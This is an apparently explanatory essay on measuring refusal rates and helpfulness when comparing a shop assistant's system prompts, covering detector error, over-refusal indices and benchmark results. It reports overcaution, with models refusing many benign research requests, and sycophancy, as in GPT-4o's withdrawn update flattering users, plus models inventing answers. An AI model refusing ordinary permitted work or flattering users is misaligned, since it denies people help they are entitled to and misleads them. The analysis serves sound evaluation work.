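A detector's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together they determine the measured rate:

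observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the refusals that the detector catches, and the second counts the answers that it flags by mistake.

Suppose the boot company's assistant truly refuses 10% of 10,000 requests. Under the old prompt, it writes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and the phrase matcher catches 95% of refusals. The new prompt calls for a softer tone, so the assistant writes replies like "That's one for our payments team!" and the matcher catches only 60%. Under both prompts, the matcher wrongly flags 2% of the replies that aren't refusals (a specificity of 0.98).

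| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals flagged | 950 | 600 |
| Answers flagged by mistake | 180 | 180 |
| Measured refusal rate | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The measured refusal rate falls by almost a third, even though the assistant declines the same number of requests. Running more requests would only make the team more confident in the drop.

The formula also shows why a detector with a high κ can be a poor choice for a shop. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the phrase list caught 56.4% of refusals and wrongly flagged 3.8% of other responses, while the SORRY-Bench classifier caught 92.6% but wrongly flagged 12.3%. If the shop refuses 2% of requests and these error rates carry over, the phrase list would give a refusal rate of 4.8% and the classifier 13.9%. The phrase list comes closer, even though it misses almost half of the refusals, because nearly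 all the responses are answers, so false alarms affect the total more than missed refusals do. GPT-4o would give 3.6%, with about half of its flags wrong.

If both error rates are the same for two prompts, the measured difference in refusal rate has the right sign and equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With that phrase list the multiplier is about 0.53, so a true fall of 10 points is measured as a fall of about 5. This relationship no longer holds if the prompt changes the error rates.

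Changes in how a model responds can affect a refusal detector. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) intervened in a model's activations and checked a phrase matcher against an independent judge. At the two strongest settings, agreement fell to 60% and 50% because the model's output had broken down into repetition that contained no refusal phrases. A system prompt rarely has such a drastic effect, but an instruction about tone affects the same words that a phrase matcher searches for.

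### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old prompt this is (0.113 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 10%, and for the new one it is (0.078 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 10%, so the difference disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same equation for judge models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates by having people label a sample that the judge has also labelled.

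The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each prompt. If it applies the old prompt's sensitivity of 0.95 to the new prompt, the formula returns 6.2%. Pooling the labels from both prompts gives a sensitivity of 0.775 and corrected rates of 12.3% and 7.7%, which widens the spurious gap from 3.5 points to 4.6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels for several models means assuming that the judge's errors are the same for all of them. Reusing labels across prompts requires the same assumption, which is likely to be false when a new prompt changes how the assistant declines.

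The correction also needs many labels, and it works best when the detector is already good. If the team labels 500 random answers per prompt, it will find about 50 refusals in each set. Assuming the main run is very large, the corrected rate then has a standard error of about 0.7 points for the old prompt and about 1.6 points for the new one. Counting the refusals among the 500 labelled answers would give a standard error of 1.3 points, so for the new prompt the team would do better to ignore the detector.

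With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a different kind of error, recommendations of items that aren't in a catalogue. On one dataset, the specificity estimate used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The labelled sample also has to resemble the responses that the team wants to measure. Campbell and colleagues describe their 200 labelled responses as randomly sampled, but their patterns flagged 50% of those and only 12.2% of all 2,390. The 200 imply a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.73, and with those values the formula turns 12.2% into −22%. If they in fact drew 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, the sample can still be useful. Of the flagged responses, 65% were refusals, and so were 5% of the unflagged ones. Weighting these shares by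 how common each group was gives

0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 12.3%

On this reading, the false alarms and missed refusals cancel almost exactly, and the published rate isn't the upper bound that Campbell and colleagues take it to be. But the cancellation is luck, and there is no reason to expect it within each type of request.

The best test of these errors across prompts concerns unsupported claims rather than refusals. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then sent follow-up messages that either asked the model to reconsider or insisted that the thing was real. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, and a separate language model, not human raters, supplied the reference labels. Over all 288 responses, the scorer had a high F₁ score (a combined measure of missed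 cases and false alarms) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

Those extremes come from small groups, 1 error in 38 responses and 7 in 21, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates (p = 0.11). A larger comparison of 300 matched pairs of responses is more convincing. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference labels showed a difference of only 2.3 points, which could be chance, so most of the apparent effect was scoring error.

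Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on another pair of prompts, with error rates estimated from 48 responses per prompt. The difference between the prompts was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference labels. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The interval is too wide to be useful, and Crayton concludes that labelling matched responses directly is better.

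### A curly apostrophe and the word "can"

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small detail of refusal detection can matter in bias audits, which test whether a model treats groups of people differently. Three small open models produced 720 responses to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Half of the prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting someone a room, and the other half asked what action to take, such as on a request for housing assistance. The study varied the groups in the users' requests rather than the system prompts, but counting refusals works the same way in both cases.

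Audits of this kind often discard refusals before scoring the rest. Kashif and colleagues flagged responses that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that were under 50 characters long. After checking the doubtful cases by hand, they confirmed 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B. On the prompts about actions, the model refused 58 of 60 concerning North Koreans and 33 of 60 concerning Americans.

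The first version of their search gave a ratio of 1.15. It missed 20 refusals in which the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, because it looked for a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so the search found only 66% of the confirmed refusals for that group and 100% for the other, which is close to the invented example of the softer prompt. Most people reading the log wouldn't notice the difference in apostrophes. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* reports the same problem in 134 responses from OpenAI's o3 and none from GPT-4o, so a phrase matcher that works on one model can fail on the next.

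Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the responses with seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a classifier for toxic comments, and four judge models. They divided the score for North Korean prompts by the score for American ones, so a ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in the responses about North Koreans.

| Instrument | Feelings, refusals left out | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals left out | Actions, refusals included |
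|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | – | – |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

The Mistral judge flagged none of the responses about actions, so it has no ratio for them. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals. The two Gemma-based judges flagged nearly everything, so they could hardly distinguish the groups.

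HurtLex appears to have detected the unequal refusals only by accident. The software split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can", so every refusal counted as hurtful language. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included fall to 0.77 and 0.97.

On the measures that could distinguish between responses, including refusals made the model look less biased against the North Korean group, even though it had refused that group more often. A polite refusal contains no biased language, so it usually scores as unbiased. A developer's checks can fail in the same way. If the boot company scores its assistant's answers on whether they are polite and avoid forbidden claims, "I'm afraid I can't help with that" gets a perfect score.

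All the refusals in the study came from one small model, and some may reflect sanctions on North Korea more than attitudes to its people. Kashif and colleagues also didn't use a random sample to estimate how many refusals their search missed, though a search for other refusal phrases found no others. Their main recommendation is to report each group's refusal rate alongside the scores of its remaining responses, which doesn't depend on how common the pattern is. They also suggest a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. Among the scored responses about feelings, 28 of the 160 about Americans did this, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans.

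### Averages over answered requests only

Leaving refusals out of an average quality score changes which requests the average covers. Suppose the boot company gets 1,000 requests, of which 800 are simple and 200 are difficult, such as questions about customs charges on returns from abroad. Under the old prompt, the assistant answers all of them. The new prompt tells the assistant to send customers to a helpline when it is unsure, and the assistant declines all 200 difficult requests. Quality is again scored out of roughly 100.

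| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on 800 simple requests | 80 | 78 |
| Quality on 200 difficult requests | 50 | Declined |
| Average over answered requests | 74 | 78 |
| Average with refusals scored as 0 | 74 | 62.4 |

The average score over answered requests rises by 4 points because the model now declines the requests on which it would have scored badly. The simple answers are slightly worse than before, and 200 customers now get no answer.

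Scoring a refusal as 0 is harsh, since a helpline number is worth something. But for the new prompt to match the old average of 74, each refusal would have to score 58, which is more than the answers it replaced scored on average. Comparing the prompts only on the 800 requests that both answered ranks them correctly, with 80 for the old prompt and 78 for the new one, but it leaves out the customers who lost most. The team therefore needs to see the number of declined requests next to either average, and the accuracy of that count depends on the refusal detector.

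*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) has a similar imbalance, though it compared models before and after training for warmth, not with different system prompts. On most of its tests, the researchers used a phrase list to remove refusals before calculating accuracy. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this removed 633 of 14,000 responses from the original Llama 70B and only 50 from the warm version. Counting refusals as wrong would lower the original model's accuracy by a relative 4.5% and the warm model's by 0.4%, shrinking any lead the original had. This correction is small, but a system prompt with instructions on when to decline could easily create a much larger imbalance.

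Refusals affect average length too. If a typical answer has 55 tokens and a refusal has 15, a prompt that makes the model refuse a fifth of all requests lowers the average to 47. A chart of token counts would show this as a saving of about 15%, even though the remaining answers are no shorter.

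## Why fewer refusals need not mean more help

Even a perfect detector would measure only how often the boot company's assistant declines requests. It would count a refusal to tell a customer about her own order the same as a refusal to give a stranger that customer's address. A lower count is an improvement only if the assistant now helps with requests it had been wrong to decline, and to check that, the team has to decide which requests the assistant should decline.

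### Two prompts with one refusal rate

Suppose a team writes 100 benign requests that the assistant should answer and 100 harmful ones that it should decline, and runs all 200 under each of two system prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.00 |

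Prompt A is nearly always right, while prompt B does no better than tossing a coin. Youden's J, an index from diagnostic medicine, separates them:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of benign requests refused

J is 1 if the assistant makes every decision correctly under a prompt, −1 if it makes every decision incorrectly, and 0 if it refuses both kinds of request equally often. The second term measures over-refusal, or declining requests the assistant should have answered.

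Real traffic rarely splits evenly. If h is the share of harmful requests, then

overall rate = h × (share of harmful refused) + (1 − h) × (share of benign refused)

In a shop, the share of harmful requests, h, might be 1%. Prompt A then refuses 5.9% of all requests and prompt B refuses 50%, so the overall rate distinguishes them. But a prompt C that refuses 2% of benign requests and no harmful ones has an overall rate of 2.0%, which looks better than prompt A's. When so few requests are harmful, the overall rate mostly measures over-refusal and contains almost no information about missed refusals.

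J has a hidden assumption too, because it gives the two shares equal weight. Let m be the cost of answering a harmful request and w the cost of refusing a benign one. The expected cost per request is

h × m × (share of harmful answered) + (1 − h) × w × (share of benign refused)

The prompt with the highest J is sure to do the least total harm only if h × m = (1 − h) × w. When h is 1%, this means that answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a benign one. That ratio may be too low for a leaked home address, but it is far too high for a rude poem about a rival shop, and prompt C would be the better choice if m were less than about three times w. A team should therefore look at both shares as well as J.

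Researchers began to test for over-refusal separately in 2023, when XSTest used 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones. That year, many developers blamed the default system prompt of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for refusals of ordinary questions. The prompt told the assistant at length to be safe, and Meta later recommended leaving it out. OR-Bench (2024) extended XSTest's approach to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, safer models tended to over-refuse more.

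Deciding which requests are benign was itself difficult. The judge models in *OR-Bench* could mark a question about which stock trading methods are illegal as harmful because it contained the word "illegal". *OR-Bench* therefore used answers from a model without moderation to check whether such questions were really harmful.

### Nineteen models on matched requests

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used J to compare 19 models on research requests in computational biology. They wrote 141 requests in 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same task to three subjects: one with no known risk, one that is borderline, and one that official lists treat as dangerous. They call the last tier dual-use because the same information could serve research or harm. In May 2026, they sent each request to each model five times, with a short system prompt that asked for complete answers.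 Three judge models labelled nearly all the responses.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

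Kimi K2.6 refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones, even though it would rank as the most cautious model by refusal rate alone. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. J is close to zero at both ends of the table because a model that refuses everything or nothing does not distinguish between requests.

A change can raise the refusal rate with no visible benefit, as happened between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Refusals of benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Going by the majority of five runs, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Dual-use refusals stayed at 100%, so the comparison could not have shown an improvement on those requests. It also included no disguised harmful requests, which Opus 4.7 might handle better. Still, Opus 4.7 was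 clearly less useful to a researcher with an ordinary question.

### What J depends on

J is only as reliable as the judgment about which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use requests in this benchmark have a legitimate research purpose, and Weidener and colleagues concede that their data can't show whether a model should refuse them. If experts decided that a model should answer them, Grok's 81.7% refusal rate would be over-refusal.

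They also calculated J after replacing the dual-use tier with 15 requests that had an explicitly harmful aim and no legitimate purpose.

| Model | J with dual-use requests | J with explicitly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.379 | 0.064 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a low J by the first measure but the second-highest J of the 19 models by the other. It refused 96% of the explicitly harmful requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones, which may well be what a research institute wants. A developer who reports J therefore has to say which requests were used to calculate it.

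The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal, and the paper gives more than one definition. Its methods section counts direct refusals and responses with no usable content. Its results section counts direct refusals and indirect ones, which deflect the request or answer a different version of it. According to a supplementary note, the main test counted all three kinds of response. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use requests, these definitions give rates of 31.0%, 42.1% and 45.9%, respectively. Grok's rate is 81.7% under all of them, so the gap between the two models depends on the definition.

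Some of the refusals may have come from a provider's separate filter rather than from the models, because the benchmark counts both. The same reason code appeared on 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals, which suggests a small set of standard templates. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their result as describing access through Anthropic's service, not the models alone. This matters for work on prompts because a developer who can rewrite a system prompt may be unable to change the provider's filter.

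The paper is a preprint from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and covers one narrow field. Its rates are weak evidence of how often any of these models would refuse a question about boots.

### The same requests under other system prompts

Weidener and colleagues also tested five of the models under four alternatives to their usual system prompt, using 36 of the requests, 12 from each risk tier. One alternative was no system prompt. The other three described the assistant as a senior researcher who uses judgment about risky information, described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, or told the assistant to refuse when in doubt. The table gives the share of the 180 responses under each prompt that were direct or indirect refusals.

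| Model | No system prompt | Senior researcher | Credentialed user | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |

Three sentences of instructions took Nova Pro from never refusing to refusing in 156 of 180 responses. The paper breaks refusals down by risk tier only for the two Claude models, but Nova Pro's total still limits how well it could have told requests apart. Only 120 of its responses were to borderline or dual-use requests, so at least 36 of the 60 responses to benign requests (60%) must have been refusals, and J can't have been higher than 0.40.

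Mistral Large 3's total of 64 refusals is consistent with almost any result. J would be 1 if the refusals included all 60 responses to dual-use requests and none to benign ones, and −1 if they included all 60 responses to benign requests and none to dual-use ones. A team that knew only the refusal rate of 35.6% could not tell whether the new prompt was excellent or useless.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign requests rose from 41.7% with no system prompt to 61.7% with a line saying that the user is a credentialed researcher, although a developer might expect that line to reduce refusals. Weidener and colleagues treat this as a real effect and say that the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals they print do (30.1–54.3% and 49.0–72.9%). The difference is 12 responses out of 60, and because each request ran five times, as few as three requests could account for all of it.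 The effect may be real, but it needs a larger test.

For DeepSeek R1, changing the definition of a refusal reverses the conclusion. If responses that the judges labelled as having no usable content count as refusals, R1 refused 93.3% of the time without a system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt, so the cautious prompt seems to have made it more willing to answer. Without those responses, the rates are 15.0% and 31.1%. The discrepancy came from one judge model, which gave that label to 58.1% of the responses it judged, including long technical answers. Weidener and colleagues noticed this only after the test and then changed the definition. That was reasonable because they had inspected the responses, but a team that hadn't could have drawn either conclusion.

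### Partial answers

A response that isn't a refusal by any definition can still be of little use. A partially compliant response, for example, addresses the request but leaves out substantial parts or hedges heavily. In the main test, 15.8% of all responses complied partially and 52.8% complied fully.

DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused similar shares of dual-use requests, 0.0% and 1.3%, but R1 gave partial answers to 36.2% of them and Nova Pro to only 2.1%. If partial answers counted as refusals, R1 would go from the lowest refusal rate of the 19 models to the eleventh-highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of these requests.

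Whether a partial answer is good depends on the request and on what is missing. For a benign request, any substantial omission makes the answer less helpful. For a risky request, leaving out the dangerous part may be the best response, while giving the full procedure with a disclaimer may be the worst. Weidener and colleagues put both of these responses in the same category, and they plan a separate study of what the answers contain.

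Suppose the boot company adds the line "Never refuse outright; always offer the customer something" to its system prompt and tests the new prompt on 100 benign requests. The figures are invented.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 80 | 74 |
| Partial answers | 5 | 24 |
| Refusals | 15 | 2 |

The refusal rate falls from 15% to 2%, but the number of customers out of 100 who get a full answer also falls, from 80 to 74, while the number who get a partial answer rises from 5 to 24. To decide whether the line helped, the company has to put a value on a partial answer. If a full answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a partial answer v, the old prompt scores 80 + 5v and the new one 74 + 24v. The new prompt is better only if v is more than about 0.32. A partial answer that gives the customer half of what she needs would be worth more than that, but one that says her fee "may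 be eligible for review" probably wouldn't.

Hedging can also mislead a judge model when the request is harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a question in Telugu about running a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person shown. One model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics, and the judge model accepted the response because of that section. This is a single example, but it shows how a system-prompt line that asks for ethical caveats could improve a safety score without making the content safer.

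### Questions that the sources can't answer

Sometimes the best response to a harmless request is to decline to answer it. If a customer asks whether a branch opens on Sunday and the company's documents give only its weekday hours, the assistant should say it doesn't know and give the branch's phone number. A prompt that discourages such replies may lead the assistant to make up an answer, such as "Yes, from 10 to 4." That answer would count as compliance, but the customer might drive to a closed branch.

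Another paper named *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), unrelated to the first, tested whether models decline when the documents they receive don't support an answer. It started with questions that leading models could answer from the documents, then altered the question or the documents. After slight alterations, a careful reader could still find the answer. Larger alterations made a reliable answer impossible, for example by removing a necessary fact or by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Each model had to answer or choose one of six reasons for declining.

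GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it could have answered, so its J was below 0.36. Models that wrongly declined fewer questions tended to answer more of those they should have declined (r = −0.78). This correlation is between models, not prompts, but it is a good reason to check whether a prompt that cuts refusals also produces more unsupported answers.

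The models were worse at giving the right reason for declining. On questions with a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, giving the correct reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Models often gave missing information as the reason when the problem was something else, such as an ambiguous question.

When an assistant declines to answer, the customer also needs the right reason. Suppose one page of the boot company's site allows 30 days for returns and another allows 28. The assistant could decline to give a deadline by saying it has no information about returns, or by pointing out the conflict. Declining is correct in both cases, and either reply would add one to the refusal count, but only the second helps the customer, who can then post her boots within 28 days to be safe.

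The models in this study are now out of date, and the alterations were artificial, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge. Real company documents have messier faults. The tests also supplied the documents directly, while a real assistant often has to search for them first, which can cause more errors.

### Scoring the answer instead of counting refusals

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced refusal-based training with a method it calls safe-completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. In one example, two messages ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks, but one is worded more suspiciously. The earlier model o3 answered the neutral message in full and flatly refused the other.

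Safe-completion training scores the response. One model rates its helpfulness and another its safety, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response with seriously dangerous details has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Suppose a curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness, a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative scores 0.6, and both score 1 for safety. Their rewards are then 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the second. A full answer can get the maximum reward of 1 if it is safe. The helpfulness score deliberately covers both direct answers and indirect help like that in the second refusal.

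OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* prints o3's and GPT-5's answers to a message about fireworks. o3 complied. GPT-5, under the new safe-completion training, declined to give the technical details even though the message was neutral. It then pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. Its answer begins "Sorry—I can't help with", so a refusal count based on a phrase list would go up because the model had become more careful, and the count would leave out the help that follows the apology.

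Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Automatic graders scored both versions' responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. It was slightly more helpful on benign and unclear requests. On malicious ones, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it gave warnings and safe alternatives where the other version refused.

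Human reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts that concerned illegal behaviour. They saw neither the models' names nor OpenAI's safety policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Smaller model: rated more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated more helpful | 32% | 56% |

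The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is less informative because the models differ in many ways besides the safety method. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose a good deal with no loss of safety, which a refusal rate could not have shown.

OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own method, and the automatic helpfulness scores have two weaknesses. First, they cover only responses that the grader judged safe, so each model's average comes from a different set of responses, as happens when a quality average leaves out refusals. Second, the grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and rewards concrete alternatives, which is close to what the training rewarded. The human ratings are better evidence, although the reviewers judged answers to other people's requests.

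All of this concerns training, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether a line in a system prompt, such as "if you can't help fully, offer what you safely can", has a similar effect. A team comparing two system prompts could still use the same scoring, by having people or a judge model grade each response for safety and for helpfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative than methods that replace refusals. It keeps the model's decisions about when to refuse but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

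### How users and judge models react to a refusal

Asking users what they think of refusals can't replace this labelling. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena and used a trained classifier to find the refusals. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, refusing on ethical grounds went with a drop in the win rate from 36% to 8%. The votes don't show how much of this drop the refusals caused, because the requests that models refuse differ from those they answer. They also don't show that the refusals were wrong, since someone who asks for help with a fraud will vote against a model that rightly declines.

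*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that judge models rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, a difference Pasch calls moderation bias. It found no such difference for technical refusals, in which the model says that it lacks the necessary data or ability. The bias probably affects many comparisons, because Li and colleagues found that most models justify their refusals mainly on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. If a developer adds a line that makes the assistant cite ethics more often, a judge's win rate may understate how much users dislike the result.

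Users' ratings may depend more on how the assistant responds than on whether it should have refused. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. A team therefore can't use participants' ratings to determine which requests the assistant should decline, and J is meaningless without that information.

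The wording of a refusal can affect how satisfied users are with it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that people in earlier user studies generally preferred refusals that offered explanations and alternatives over bare denials. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent.

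In the same experiment, participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A prompt that led the model to invent a time instead of saying "I don't know the Sunday hours" could therefore raise satisfaction scores, at least among customers who hadn't yet found out that the time was made up.

Kireyev studied what users do after a refusal rather than what they say about it. A model with random output sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. If chance decides which users get the refusal, the difference in their later behaviour is an effect of the refusal. Kireyev used two public collections of chat logs, kept only the requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, and measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first response. For requests without a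 close match, Kireyev adjusted statistically for content and riskiness.

The logs gave reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data source. In seven of them, a refusal significantly lowered the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. Since the effect varies so much between groups of users, a team would have to measure it in its own logs. The method also assumes that nothing outside the measured content of a request affects both the model's decision to refuse and the user's decision to continue. Kireyev can examine this assumption but cannot prove it.

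Continuing a conversation is a doubtful sign of help. The customer who learns from one reply that any branch will exchange her boots has no reason to write again. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in one of the collections, refusals seemed to increase the share of users who continued by 8.2 percentage points, though the uncertainty range included no effect and a decrease. Kireyev attributes the increase to users who kept retrying the refused request. A team that counted further messages as engagement would have recorded each retry as a success.

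## User approval, judge scores and prompts tuned to them

Users' clicks and judge models' scores reflect more of an answer than word counts and refusal rates do, so they should be harder to raise without helping anyone. But in April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update within days of releasing it, even though users in a trial had seemed to like it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had updated the model behind ChatGPT, not its system prompt, but teams compare prompts using the same signals that misled OpenAI.

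OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely, and this update added a signal based on those clicks. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this an early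 assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes.

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The same thing could happen at the boot company. Suppose a customer plans to glue a loose sole back on himself and asks whether that's all right. He may well give "Great idea!" a thumbs-up. If the glue voids his guarantee, he finds out months later, when he is no longer being asked to rate the chat.

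OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with other users'. The users who got the new model seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A team that writes a prompt to earn more thumbs-ups and then tests it by counting thumbs-ups has the same problem.

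Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were favourable, which it now calls the wrong decision. Testers may feel that something is off about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens. Still, their unease was a good reason to look more closely before the release.

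System-prompt edits played a small part in the repair. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes the prompt change as a temporary fix, which fits this timeline. OpenAI gives no figures for how much it helped. The company evidently expected a prompt to reduce sycophancy, and its first account lists system prompts alongside training techniques among the longer-term fixes. If a prompt can make a model less agreeable, a line such as "be warm and supportive" can presumably make it more agreeable, which could bring extra clicks.

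OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new models early. Problems with behaviour, including personality, can now block a release even if the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, but it doesn't say how it would measure that.

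### More searches from worse results

Usage data covers all users, including the majority who never click thumbs up or down, but it can also be misleading. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Yet queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, and executives used both measures to track Bing's progress.

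People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more relevant compared with the search results. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

They split the total number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

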